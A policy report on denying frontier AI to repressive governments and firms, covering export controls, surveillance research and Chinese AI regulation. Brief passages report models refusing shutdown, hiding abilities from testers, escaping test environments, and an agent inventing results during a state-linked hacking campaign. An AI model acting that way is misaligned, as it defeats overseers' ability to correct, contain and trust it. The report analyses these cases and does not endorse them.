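# Can democracies keep frontier AI from governments and firms that disregard human rights?

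## Who counts as a non-responsible actor, and what does frontier AI require?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The United States and China lead its development by a wide margin. By 2024 both countries, the European Union and the United Kingdom had written or proposed rules for the companies that build it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sorted the duties in such rules into four kinds: notifying the government before a very large training run, informing it about physical and digital security, reporting large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and sharing the results of safety tests.

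These duties bind developers that work in the state's territory or have their headquarters there. A company elsewhere can build an equally capable model without being bound by them. It may also benefit from the restrictions on its competitors, since Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a state that slows its own AI development alone risks falling behind its rivals. If that company answers to a government that jails critics or tracks a minority, people have reason to fear deliberate misuse of the model as well as accidents.

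In this report, a non-responsible actor is a government or firm that develops or uses powerful AI without giving weight to human rights. This definition is hard to apply because outsiders cannot observe how much weight an organisation gives to them. They can instead judge it by its home country's regime, its own conduct, or its published commitments. The choice of test matters because each one identifies different actors as non-responsible.

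### Regime, conduct and commitments

Existing indices rate regimes on rights and democracy. In *Countries and Territories*, Freedom House, a US non-profit, gives 208 countries and territories a score out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts, sorts countries into liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies and closed autocracies. Its latest results are in Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), *Democracy Report 2026*.

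The US government also keeps a list of countries under a US arms embargo, called Country Group D:5 in its export regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, takes the list from the State Department, according to BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. The State Department's regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, gives several grounds for refusing arms. Some come from laws on religious freedom and child soldiers, and another is that a sale would not serve world peace and US security and foreign policy. So D:5 is based partly on human rights and partly on which countries the US considers adversaries.

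| Country | Freedom House score | Class in Nord and colleagues, end of 2025 | In D:5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 9 | Closed autocracy | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | 9 | Closed autocracy | No |
| Iran | 10 | Electoral autocracy | Yes |
| Russia | 12 | Electoral autocracy | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | 18 | Autocracy | No |
| India | 62 | Electoral autocracy | No |
| United States | 81 | Electoral democracy | No |

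Both indices put China and Saudi Arabia in the same category, yet only China is in D:5. V-Dem classifies India as an autocracy, while Freedom House rates it "Partly Free". It is also unclear where to draw the line. Nord and colleagues count 92 autocracies, home to 74% of the world's people, so a rule against autocracies would cover more than half of all governments. They also find 21 countries so close to the boundary between democracy and autocracy that measurement error could move them across it.

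Ratings also change. In 2025 the United States lost its V-Dem status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. Freedom House still rates the country Free, but its score of 81 is the lowest it has received since the organisation began publishing scores on this scale in 2002.

The great advantage of a regime test is that an exporter can apply it, because nobody has to prove anything about the recipient beyond where it or its ultimate parent is based. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that US law requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the company operates somewhere else. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that this includes China.

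A conduct test requires proof. The main US instrument for applying one is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. In 2019 the Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations over abuses against Uighurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. They were the regional police authority, 19 bodies under it and eight companies, according to Li's *US Department of Commerce Adds 28 Chinese Organizations to Its Entity List*. When the department listed eleven more organisations in Burma, China, Nicaragua and Russia, it reaffirmed that protecting human rights is a ground for listing, according to BIS's *Commerce Adds Eleven to Entity List for Human Rights Abuses* (2023).

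Judging actors by their conduct comes closest to the definition of a non-responsible actor. But evidence of that conduct usually emerges after the harm, and sometimes no one ever weighs it. In 2011 members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, sued Cisco, a US maker of network equipment. They alleged that Cisco had developed custom software for China's "Golden Shield" surveillance system and that the authorities used it to identify, arrest and torture members. Cisco denies wrongdoing and says it does not customise products to facilitate repression, as Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win* reports.

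In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not allow such a claim, so after fifteen years no court had tried the facts. In *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, Scheffer (2026) argues that US companies can now help repressive governments with little fear of federal civil suits. Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs.

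The third thing to look at is commitments, such as a company's human rights policy or an AI developer's published account of the dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Commitments are useful because they cover future conduct, but they are easy to make, and an outsider often cannot tell whether a company keeps them.

### A Chinese lab, a Gulf fund and a US contractor

A private Chinese lab that trains general-purpose models fails the regime test under either index and under D:5. Opening an office in Singapore would not help, because the licence rule depends on where the parent company is based. Under a conduct test, the answer depends on what the lab has sold and to whom. The US government put the eight companies on the Entity List in 2019 because it tied them to abuses in Xinjiang. Treating a lab with no comparable contracts the same way would mean treating its nationality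 as conduct. The lab may also publish safety and human rights policies as good as any other lab's, but it is doubtful whether it could keep a promise that its government wanted it to break. That depends more on Chinese law and politics than on the lab.

MGX, an investment company chaired by the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), is a harder case. Two Abu Dhabi organisations, the AI conglomerate G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, launched it in 2024. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that MGX owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. MGX fails the Freedom House version of the regime test because the UAE scores 18.

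MGX passes the D:5 version of the test. In July 2026 the US moved the Emirates into a favoured export group, citing military and commercial ties and the country's own export controls (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026). BIS also said that it intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX. The conduct test is hard to apply to a fund. MGX buys shares, so anyone looking for a record of abuse has to look at the state behind it or the companies it finances, and decide how much of their conduct to attribute to the fund. A test of commitments has the same problem, because the safety policies that matter most here belong to the developers in which MGX invests.

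Palantir, a US company that sells data analysis software to armies, police forces and immigration authorities, passes the regime test. It also does well on commitments. In a letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Palantir (2026) describes a human rights policy that cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a procedure for assessing risks to rights, and a practice of turning down work that conflicts with its values.

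The dispute over Palantir is about its conduct. The company supplies US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) with a tool that finds the likely addresses of people the agency wants to deport. EFF argues that Palantir's tools support abusive enforcement and that the company's answers fall short of its own promises. *Surveillance Businesses Have Human Rights Responsibilities* (Stanley, 2025) reports that Amnesty International has called on Palantir to stop the work altogether. Palantir replies that the tool locates specific individuals, such as those with final removal orders, and denies building any master database of citizens. It also says it will keep to its commitments "even if we are unable to publicly report on the specifics", which leaves outsiders with little to check.

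So the Chinese lab can fail on regime alone, the fund's result depends on the list used, and the US company fails only the conduct test. The regime test is better if the worry is that a government will take over a model and use it against its people, since a firm's good record offers little protection against that, while the conduct test is better for addressing harm that a product is doing now. The US chip rules go mainly by country because a licensing officer can look a country up. This approach misses both favoured autocracies and domestic contractors. Whether democracies apply the label evenly is also disputed.

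### What it takes to build a frontier model

A frontier developer needs chips, the machines that make chips, data, algorithms, skilled people and money. A government can restrict access to some of these much more easily than others.

Chips come first because frontier AI needs so much compute, the computing power used to train and run models. By Belfield's figures, training OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations and training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. A frontier model may now need 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips to train, according to Barnett. The chips are also unevenly distributed across countries. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold or made since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

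A few factories produce nearly all high-end AI chips. They depend on a few suppliers of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy, and of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Nuclear exporters control dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military or repressive uses. According to Belfield, each of these goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. With so few suppliers, a handful of governments can control the AI chip supply if they agree to.

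Unlike chips, data and algorithms are information, so they cross borders easily. A model learns from huge collections of text, code and images, much of it from the open internet. Algorithms are the methods for turning data and compute into a capable model, and they improve quickly. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year by a factor of between 3 and 60. Even at a factor of 3, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years. A limit on chips is therefore much more effective at holding back the newest models than last year's.

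Few people can advance the frontier, and those who can may move or be recruited. Raising enough money has become harder because the sums have grown. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in 2026 from backers including the Gulf fund MGX, which has raised around $50 billion for AI, according to Semafor. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. A rich state can cover such a shortfall but a private lab cannot, so money is a bigger obstacle for a Chinese start-up than for a Gulf fund.

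### Training a model and running it

A trained model is a very long list of numbers called weights. At the start of training, the weights are random and the model produces nonsense. The developer's software shows the model a piece of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Thousands of chips share the work and must keep exchanging results, so training a frontier model occupies an enormous cluster for months.

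Running the model, which engineers call inference, doesn't change its weights. The chips hold the weights in memory and pass each request through them once for every word or word fragment of the answer. Because the weights no longer need correcting, a model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a single cluster of a few chips, as Barnett notes. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable hard drive. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it with some further training.

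A few chips are enough to run one copy of a model. A company with millions of customers needs far more, and so would a government that wanted a model to read an entire population's messages. Newer models also give better answers when they run for longer, which takes more compute. A shortage of chips can therefore limit how widely an actor uses a model it already has, but it will not keep a security service from using one copy against a short list of dissidents.

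This asymmetry makes timing important. Before training, a government can look for large chip purchases, buildings and power bills, but afterwards it would have to track the model file. Barnett doubts that a state could ever prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of a model, even if it had.

### Four routes to capability

An actor whom democracies would like to exclude can get hold of frontier AI, or something close to it, in four ways.

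A non-responsible actor can buy chips or rent compute in somebody else's data centre, but to train its own model it still has to find the data, researchers and money. Renting matters because ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and several of them rent it to customers around the world. A renter can use chips that never enter its own country, so a rule about shipping goods may not cover the transaction.

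A country that makes its own chips no longer has to buy them abroad, but it must obtain everything that chip factories need. China has made more progress than any other restricted country, but Epoch AI still expects Huawei, China's best-known AI chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the US company Nvidia in 2026.

An actor can avoid much of the expense of training by using or copying someone else's model. The simplest way is to pay for access, in which case the developer keeps the weights, sees the requests and can close the account. A customer can also save a strong model's answers in bulk and train its own model to imitate them. This method, called distillation, avoids much of the research and data collection that went into the original, though it still needs some compute. An actor that stole the weights would have the model itself.

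Finally, some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. An actor who downloads them can skip training and needs only enough chips to run the model. The developer cannot recall the weights or see what people do with them, and a user with modest skill can train away the model's built-in refusals.

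## Would denying frontier AI to repressive governments protect people's rights?

Denying a repressive government frontier AI protects people only if the harm they face depends on that AI. A police force that tracks protesters with ten-year-old software loses little when it cannot buy this year's chips. The effect of denial may differ for repression at home, attacks and espionage abroad, and military use.

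Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for denial on the grounds that authoritarian governments have always needed people willing to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could remove that need. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells frontier models and competes with the Chinese labs it wants to restrict. Its argument is also largely about AI that does not exist yet, while the best measurements of AI's effect on repression concern older technology.

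### Repression at home

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinese police use facial recognition. The economists identified 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from news reports in the GDELT event database. From a Finance Ministry database of about three million contracts, they identified 28,023 between security agencies and facial recognition firms. They then used software registrations to track what those firms went on to develop.

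The economists first tested whether police bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the administrative level below a province) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of AI rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. A standard deviation measures how widely figures spread around their average. Something else, such as a booming local economy, might have caused both increases, so the economists repeated the test using only the unrest that local weather could predict. The effect grew to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer officers a year later and gave more of the new ones desk jobs, which fits Anthropic's point about human enforcers.

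It was harder to find out whether the technology worked. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison would make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how prefectures reacted to weather that tends to bring people onto the streets. Leaving out the control variables, their model was:

unrest = a × AI stock + b × weather + c × (weather × AI stock)

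The AI stock is what the local police had bought up to the previous quarter. A negative c means that AI weakens the effect of the weather on unrest. In the basic version, b was 0.92 and c was −0.23. One standard deviation more of protest-prone weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations where police had an average stock of AI, and by 0.69, about a quarter less, where their stock was one standard deviation larger. The reduction was about half where police had also bought cameras. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools made no detectable difference, so the effect probably comes from police use and not from good local government in general.

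The estimate of c is imprecise, and in two of the four versions of the model it is statistically significant only at the looser 10% level. The purchases, unlike the weather, were not random. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Still, this is unusually direct evidence that AI can suppress protest. The systems were bought under contracts signed between 2013 and 2019, so denying China frontier AI now would not remove them.

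Denying frontier AI to repressive governments would not put their suppliers out of business either. In the two years after a firm won its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary commercial customers. These firms also became three times as likely to start exporting.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found 1,636 publicly reported deals to export surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, including 250 from China and 215 from the United States. Compared with its trade in other advanced technologies, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies. US exports showed no such pattern. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest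 at home, while mature democracies were not.

The quality of elections fell in the autocracies and weak democracies that bought the most surveillance technology from China during unrest. The economists do not think the imports caused this, since a government that is becoming more repressive may buy cameras and rig elections at the same time. They found a similar, though less certain, pattern for purchases from the United States. A democracy that wants to keep this technology from such governments can stop its own companies from selling it, but it cannot control sales by China, the largest exporter.

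Chinese authorities have since begun using language models as well as cameras. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), an Australian Strategic Policy Institute report with funding from the Human Rights Foundation, traced their use through procurement documents, company filings and job adverts. Prosecutors in Shanghai trained models on more than 200,000 legal documents and added DeepSeek, a Chinese model, in March 2025. A prosecutor who prefers probation when the system recommends prison has to justify the difference in writing. Fujian's prison administration said it was using DeepSeek to profile prisoners from their communications, family background and risk assessments. By October 2024, 89 judicial bodies were using a language model from iFlyTek, one of the companies the US had put on the Entity List over Xinjiang five years earlier.

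These are Chinese models, and probably none of these tasks needs the best model in the world. Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI increases existing dangers in China's courts but does not clearly create new ones. Some Chinese users do turn to American models. OpenAI has banned accounts whose users wanted help with social media monitoring tools, but they typically asked for designs or promotional material and did not run the monitoring on ChatGPT. It banned another group that sought such help in 2026, according to OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026).

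A better model might help repressive governments most with censorship. AI already deletes banned posts within seconds, but Ryan and colleagues found more than 100 job adverts for human censors, who catch the satire and coded language that software misses. Law (2026), in *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship*, attributes this weakness to an "authoritarian data problem": people who fear punishment write less about politics or disguise what they mean, so models have fewer examples to learn from. Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist with a stake in this conclusion, but it has some experimental support. Eddie Yang found that AI censors became less accurate where earlier repression was heavier, and that their accuracy fell further in a crisis, according to an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023).

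Yang also found that the existence of free countries can improve a censor's AI. Law, however, expects foreign data to help little because political slang on Chinese platforms differs so much from what people write on X. A frontier model could weaken the protection this slang provides if it could interpret puns it had never seen. Ryan and colleagues expect future advances to replace most remaining human reviewers. Even then, a shortage of chips might limit how many people's messages the model could read.

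Speakers of minority languages in China have a similar protection for now. The Chinese government wants AI that can monitor Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, but most commercial models, including DeepSeek, do this poorly because there are few paying customers for it. The state is now funding the work itself. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, describes an obstacle that no model would remove: local officials have strong incentives to manipulate the figures Beijing uses to judge them.

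### Attacks and espionage abroad

Hacking depends much more on the quality of the model. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group had used its coding agent to try to spy on about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to the Chinese state. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes it as the first publicly reported, largely autonomous cyber attack at scale outside a laboratory. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in at a few decision points. Few of the intrusions succeeded. The agent also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check them.

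Nobody could have run this campaign with facial recognition software or an early chatbot. But a ban on chip exports would not have prevented it, because the attackers were customers of Anthropic, an American company, and needed no chips of their own. Their use of its service also gave Anthropic a chance to detect them, which no developer would have had if they had used an open-weight model.

An open-weight model would have been a weaker tool, though. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and leading American models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models succeeded six or seven times in ten with their safeguards switched off. So denying a government the best models would have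 reduced its capabilities that summer but not eliminated them.

Even a lead of a few months can be valuable in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the time to repair their software. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software flaws. That month, Firefox's makers fixed more security bugs than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have exploited flaws like these before anyone repaired them. A lead does not give protesters a comparable way to prepare for better facial recognition.

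How much this protects human rights depends on who the victims are. The targets in the 2025 case were companies and public bodies. Stolen records can expose dissidents or their relatives, but governments were already breaking into critics' phones with commercial spyware that didn't need frontier AI.

### Military use

China's armed forces have openly tried to buy American AI chips. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarises the company's study of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 mention specific chips. Nvidia's A100, which the US barred from sale to China in October 2022, appears in 177 records, and the newer H100 in 58. The largest contract, worth about $55 million, was for a cluster of 474 machines at the National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the US Entity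 List since 2015.

WireScreen concludes that export controls caused failed tenders and shortages but did not cut off the military. The records support a narrower claim because they show what units asked for and sometimes who won the contract, but not whether the restricted chips reached the military, as The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* points out. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that China's military does not rely on his company's chips, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026).

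C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, while obscuring their links to military and intelligence bodies. The chips cost $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. A frontier training run can take 10,000 or more chips, but an army may not want to train a frontier model. In *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs*, Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, says that a single server is enough to adapt a leading Chinese open-weight model for autonomous weapons or cyber operations. One military cyber unit in WireScreen's records wanted its servers for cracking passwords, which does not require an AI model.

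Drawing on cases like these, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that US policy treats the compute behind a model as a measure of its danger, mainly because chips are easier to count than harm. That measure misses small systems built for one purpose. Ukraine's army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on hardware with roughly a fourteenth of the power of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip. Someone in China has compiled images to train software to find the radars and missile launchers on US and allied destroyers. Gupta and Reddie add that Chinese firms trained strong general-purpose models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that the export rules allowed.

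Gupta and Reddie also see a political drawback. The US government never defined the "weaponisation" it wanted to prevent, so it had no fixed standard to apply when companies asked for looser rules. In January 2025 it announced a worldwide system of chip limits, and within four months it said it would withdraw them, citing the burden on industry and diplomacy. In December 2025 it approved sales of the H200 to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie would instead judge a system by its intended use and by tests of the harm it can do, and set chip limits according to the results.

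The Ukrainian example is convincing because soldiers are using those models in a war. The image collection is weaker evidence, since a training set is not a working weapon. DeepSeek-R1 may show only that the US set its chip limits too high. A government can run the proposed tests on products before its own companies export them, but not on what a foreign army has built in secret. Gupta and Reddie accept that compute matters and that developers could tune models to pass the tests.

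Supporters of denial can accept that small models are dangerous and still argue that frontier models add scale and autonomy. Woodward and Rogoyski write that hacking which once took a team of experts can now run continuously and in many places at once. A chip shortage would reduce the number of places. The 2025 campaign and the tests of Kimi K3 support this argument in the case of hacking, but the evidence from the battlefield is weaker. Anthropic reports that China's military has procured DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, but that does not show that the swarms work, or that a better model would make them much more dangerous. Chip limits could therefore slow large-scale cyber operations while doing almost nothing to stop cheap drones that recognise their targets.

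### What residents would lose

The people denial is meant to protect also use AI. A Chinese hospital or university may need the same chips as a weapons laboratory, and the purchases C4ADS found give exporters a reason to distrust both. Gupta and Reddie argue that compute limits hold back developers in poorer countries and make them dependent on foreign services, but do not measure the loss.

Losing access to foreign models can also mean losing access to information. Ryan and colleagues report that Chinese developers must discard any source of training data in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal or undesirable", and that they need official approval before releasing a model to the public. A student in China who cannot reach a foreign model is left with one the state has approved. Beijing is responsible for much of this loss, because its approval system would keep most foreign models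 from the public even if American companies wanted to offer them.

Some people get around such barriers with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location. The users who asked ChatGPT for help with monitoring systems in OpenAI's 2026 case did this too. A countrywide block that defeated VPNs would stop both them and the student. Closing accounts based on what their users do would let the student keep access, but the developer can act only after someone has made a suspicious request. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* also warns that such users may use several companies' models.

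Broad rules can also cut off people whom nobody meant to exclude. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and public bodies in allied democracies lost access without warning.

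## What can law restrain inside countries with weak rights protections?

China regulates its AI companies in detail. If its laws also protected people from the misuse of AI, democracies would have less reason to withhold the technology. The usual objection, which is mostly right, is that the Chinese government can discipline a company within days but answers to no independent court, press or legislature itself. However, the government does not always act quickly against companies, and it sometimes punishes its own officials.

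### How quickly the state restrains firms

Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021. Two days later the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, opened an investigation and barred Didi from signing up new users. Within a week it had ordered app stores to remove the app. In July 2022 it fined the company 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, for offences that included illegally collecting 107 million records of passengers' faces. The CAC did not need a court's permission for any of this. Passengers gained some privacy, but the CAC had opened the case on national security grounds, probably in response to the foreign listing.

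The Chinese government can act just as fast on AI. On 16 October 2026, the Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for large models and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). The public had until 15 November to comment, but exporters had to register from the first day, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国常会：加强风险研判评估 守牢AI安全底线*.

A general AI law has taken much longer, and China still has none at the national level, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) points out. The State Council, China's cabinet, put such a law on its legislative plan in 2023. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said the government would speed up work on a comprehensive law and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

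Wang also offered industry concessions. iFeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) reports that companies will get transition periods and "sandboxes" where they can test products under looser supervision. In return, they will have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. The CAC made a similar compromise in 2023, when it dropped a proposal that developers guarantee the accuracy of their training data and instead asked them to improve that accuracy. Beijing seems to move fast when it sees a security threat but more slowly when a rule might hold back an industry it wants to grow.

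### What the rules require of companies

China's main rules for chatbots and image generators are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. They apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in China. A provider must use lawfully obtained training data, get consent where the data includes personal information, and take steps to prevent discrimination. It must also uphold "core socialist values" and keep its model from producing anything that could subvert state power.

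If the service could influence public opinion, the provider must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the CAC. The 5% limit on undesirable training material comes from the technical standard for that assessment. After launch, a provider that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. Inspectors can demand details of the training data and the algorithm, and can suspend the service.

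The Interim Measures do not cover an organisation that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Labs can therefore experiment freely before release. The exemption also appears to include the systems that Shanghai's prosecutors and Fujian's prisons use, since those systems serve officials. The registration and assessment duties are administrative rules, which agencies can rewrite without a vote in the legislature. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation* (Mondaq), the Chinese firm AFD China recommends turning them into higher-level law to make them easier to enforce.

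Since September 2025 providers have also had to label what their models generate. One label is visible or audible to users, and another is in the file's metadata and identifies the provider. Online platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users when they find it. The CAC enforces these rules with the industry ministry, the police and the broadcasting regulator. A customer can ask for content without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record of the request for at least six months. The labels help people recognise faked videos, and the records help the police find the people who made them, including satirists as well as fraudsters.

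China's newest rules deal with AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the planning agency and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. China is also drafting a compulsory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse of the consultancy Concordia AI, quoted in The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, says it would be the first in the world.

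### What the rules require of the state

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, covers state bodies. They may process personal data only within their legal powers and as far as their duties require. However, they don't need consent, and they don't have to inform the person if doing so would impede their work, which police tracking a dissident can easily argue.

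The penalties differ too. A company that seriously breaks the law risks a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its annual turnover. When a state body breaks the law, the body above it or the data protection authorities order it to correct itself, and the officials responsible may face discipline.

Chinese courts enforce privacy against businesses. In 2021 a court in Hangzhou ordered a wildlife park to delete the facial data of Guo Bing, a legal scholar who had sued over its use of face scans at the entrance. People can also sue government agencies, but the courts answer to the Communist Party. In 2017 Zhou Qiang, then president of the Supreme People's Court, told judges to resist judicial independence, calling it a mistaken Western idea.

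A scandal in Zhengzhou is the best evidence that officials can sometimes be restrained. In June 2022, local officials turned the covid health codes of 1,317 bank customers red, which kept them from travelling to protest about their frozen deposits. The customers complained online, Chinese newspapers reported the story, and the city's discipline commission punished five officials. Publicity can therefore work against local abuses that embarrass the leadership, but it is much less likely to work against surveillance the leadership has ordered, because censors can remove the complaints and no higher authority can discipline the leadership.

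### Official warnings about loss of control

Chinese officials have become more worried about accidents, including people losing control of an AI system. Their views appear most fully in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260, a national standards committee, writes under the CAC's guidance. The first edition, in 2024, dealt mainly with flaws in AI systems and dangers in their use. The 2025 revision gave more attention to effects on employment and ethics. It also warned that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence, copy itself and compete with humanity for control, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us*.

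The third edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), describes models that have already refused to shut down, hidden their abilities from testers, or broken out of a test environment into real systems. It recommends giving each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and requiring human approval for risky actions (OhmyNews, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*). The Framework is not binding, but Wen Yuheng, a law professor, said in an interview reproduced in Chinese Press' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies.

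In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an even starker warning. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could produce AI that has goals in conflict with human expectations and might threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the essay does not call for slower development, and it may express only the journal's opinion.

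Qing proposes better monitoring technology, emergency response systems, help for developing countries, and international cooperation that starts with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief. In Qing's account, Western countries start from individual rights, while developing countries balance the individual against the public interest. Qing concludes that each state should choose its own way of governing AI. That would leave outsiders little standing to object to how a government uses AI on its own population.

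In these documents, "safety" also covers the political system. TC260's list of AI risks includes foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips and software and, as OhmyNews notes, threats to ideological security. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, put hostile "public-opinion wars" at the top of his concerns, according to NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes*. When Wang spoke about people's rights at the November press conference, the examples were algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes and leaks of private data, as ITHome's *国家发改委：强化对 AI 就业替代风险监测预警* reports. The proposed remedy was to trace and punish people who abuse AI, which expands the work of the police without placing new limits on them.

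### How Chinese developers compare with American ones

Chinese and American developers differ partly in what they publish. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a US group that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with a policy for handling their models' most serious risks. None is Chinese, although Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed an international pledge in 2024 to publish such a policy.

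A broader assessment shows less of a national divide. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a US non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, had outside experts grade nine companies on six areas of safety. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, the other two Chinese companies, ranked below Meta but above xAI.

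The leading American companies therefore score higher than any Chinese one, but being American doesn't guarantee a good grade. Axios reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the grades measure company practices and do not certify that a model is safe. The grades may also underrate Chinese companies, because outsiders never see the security assessments those companies submit to the government. But these assessments focus on forbidden content, so a model could pass one without anyone testing whether it would help build a weapon.

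Chinese developers may also feel less urgency because their models are weaker. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has suggested that they may need to speed up before they "also feel the risks" that American companies debate, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Some of those risks have already appeared in Chinese models. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the restrictions of a British government test environment, according to The Standard. In a paper that lists its founder as an author, DeepSeek warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

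### The Gulf states and Russia

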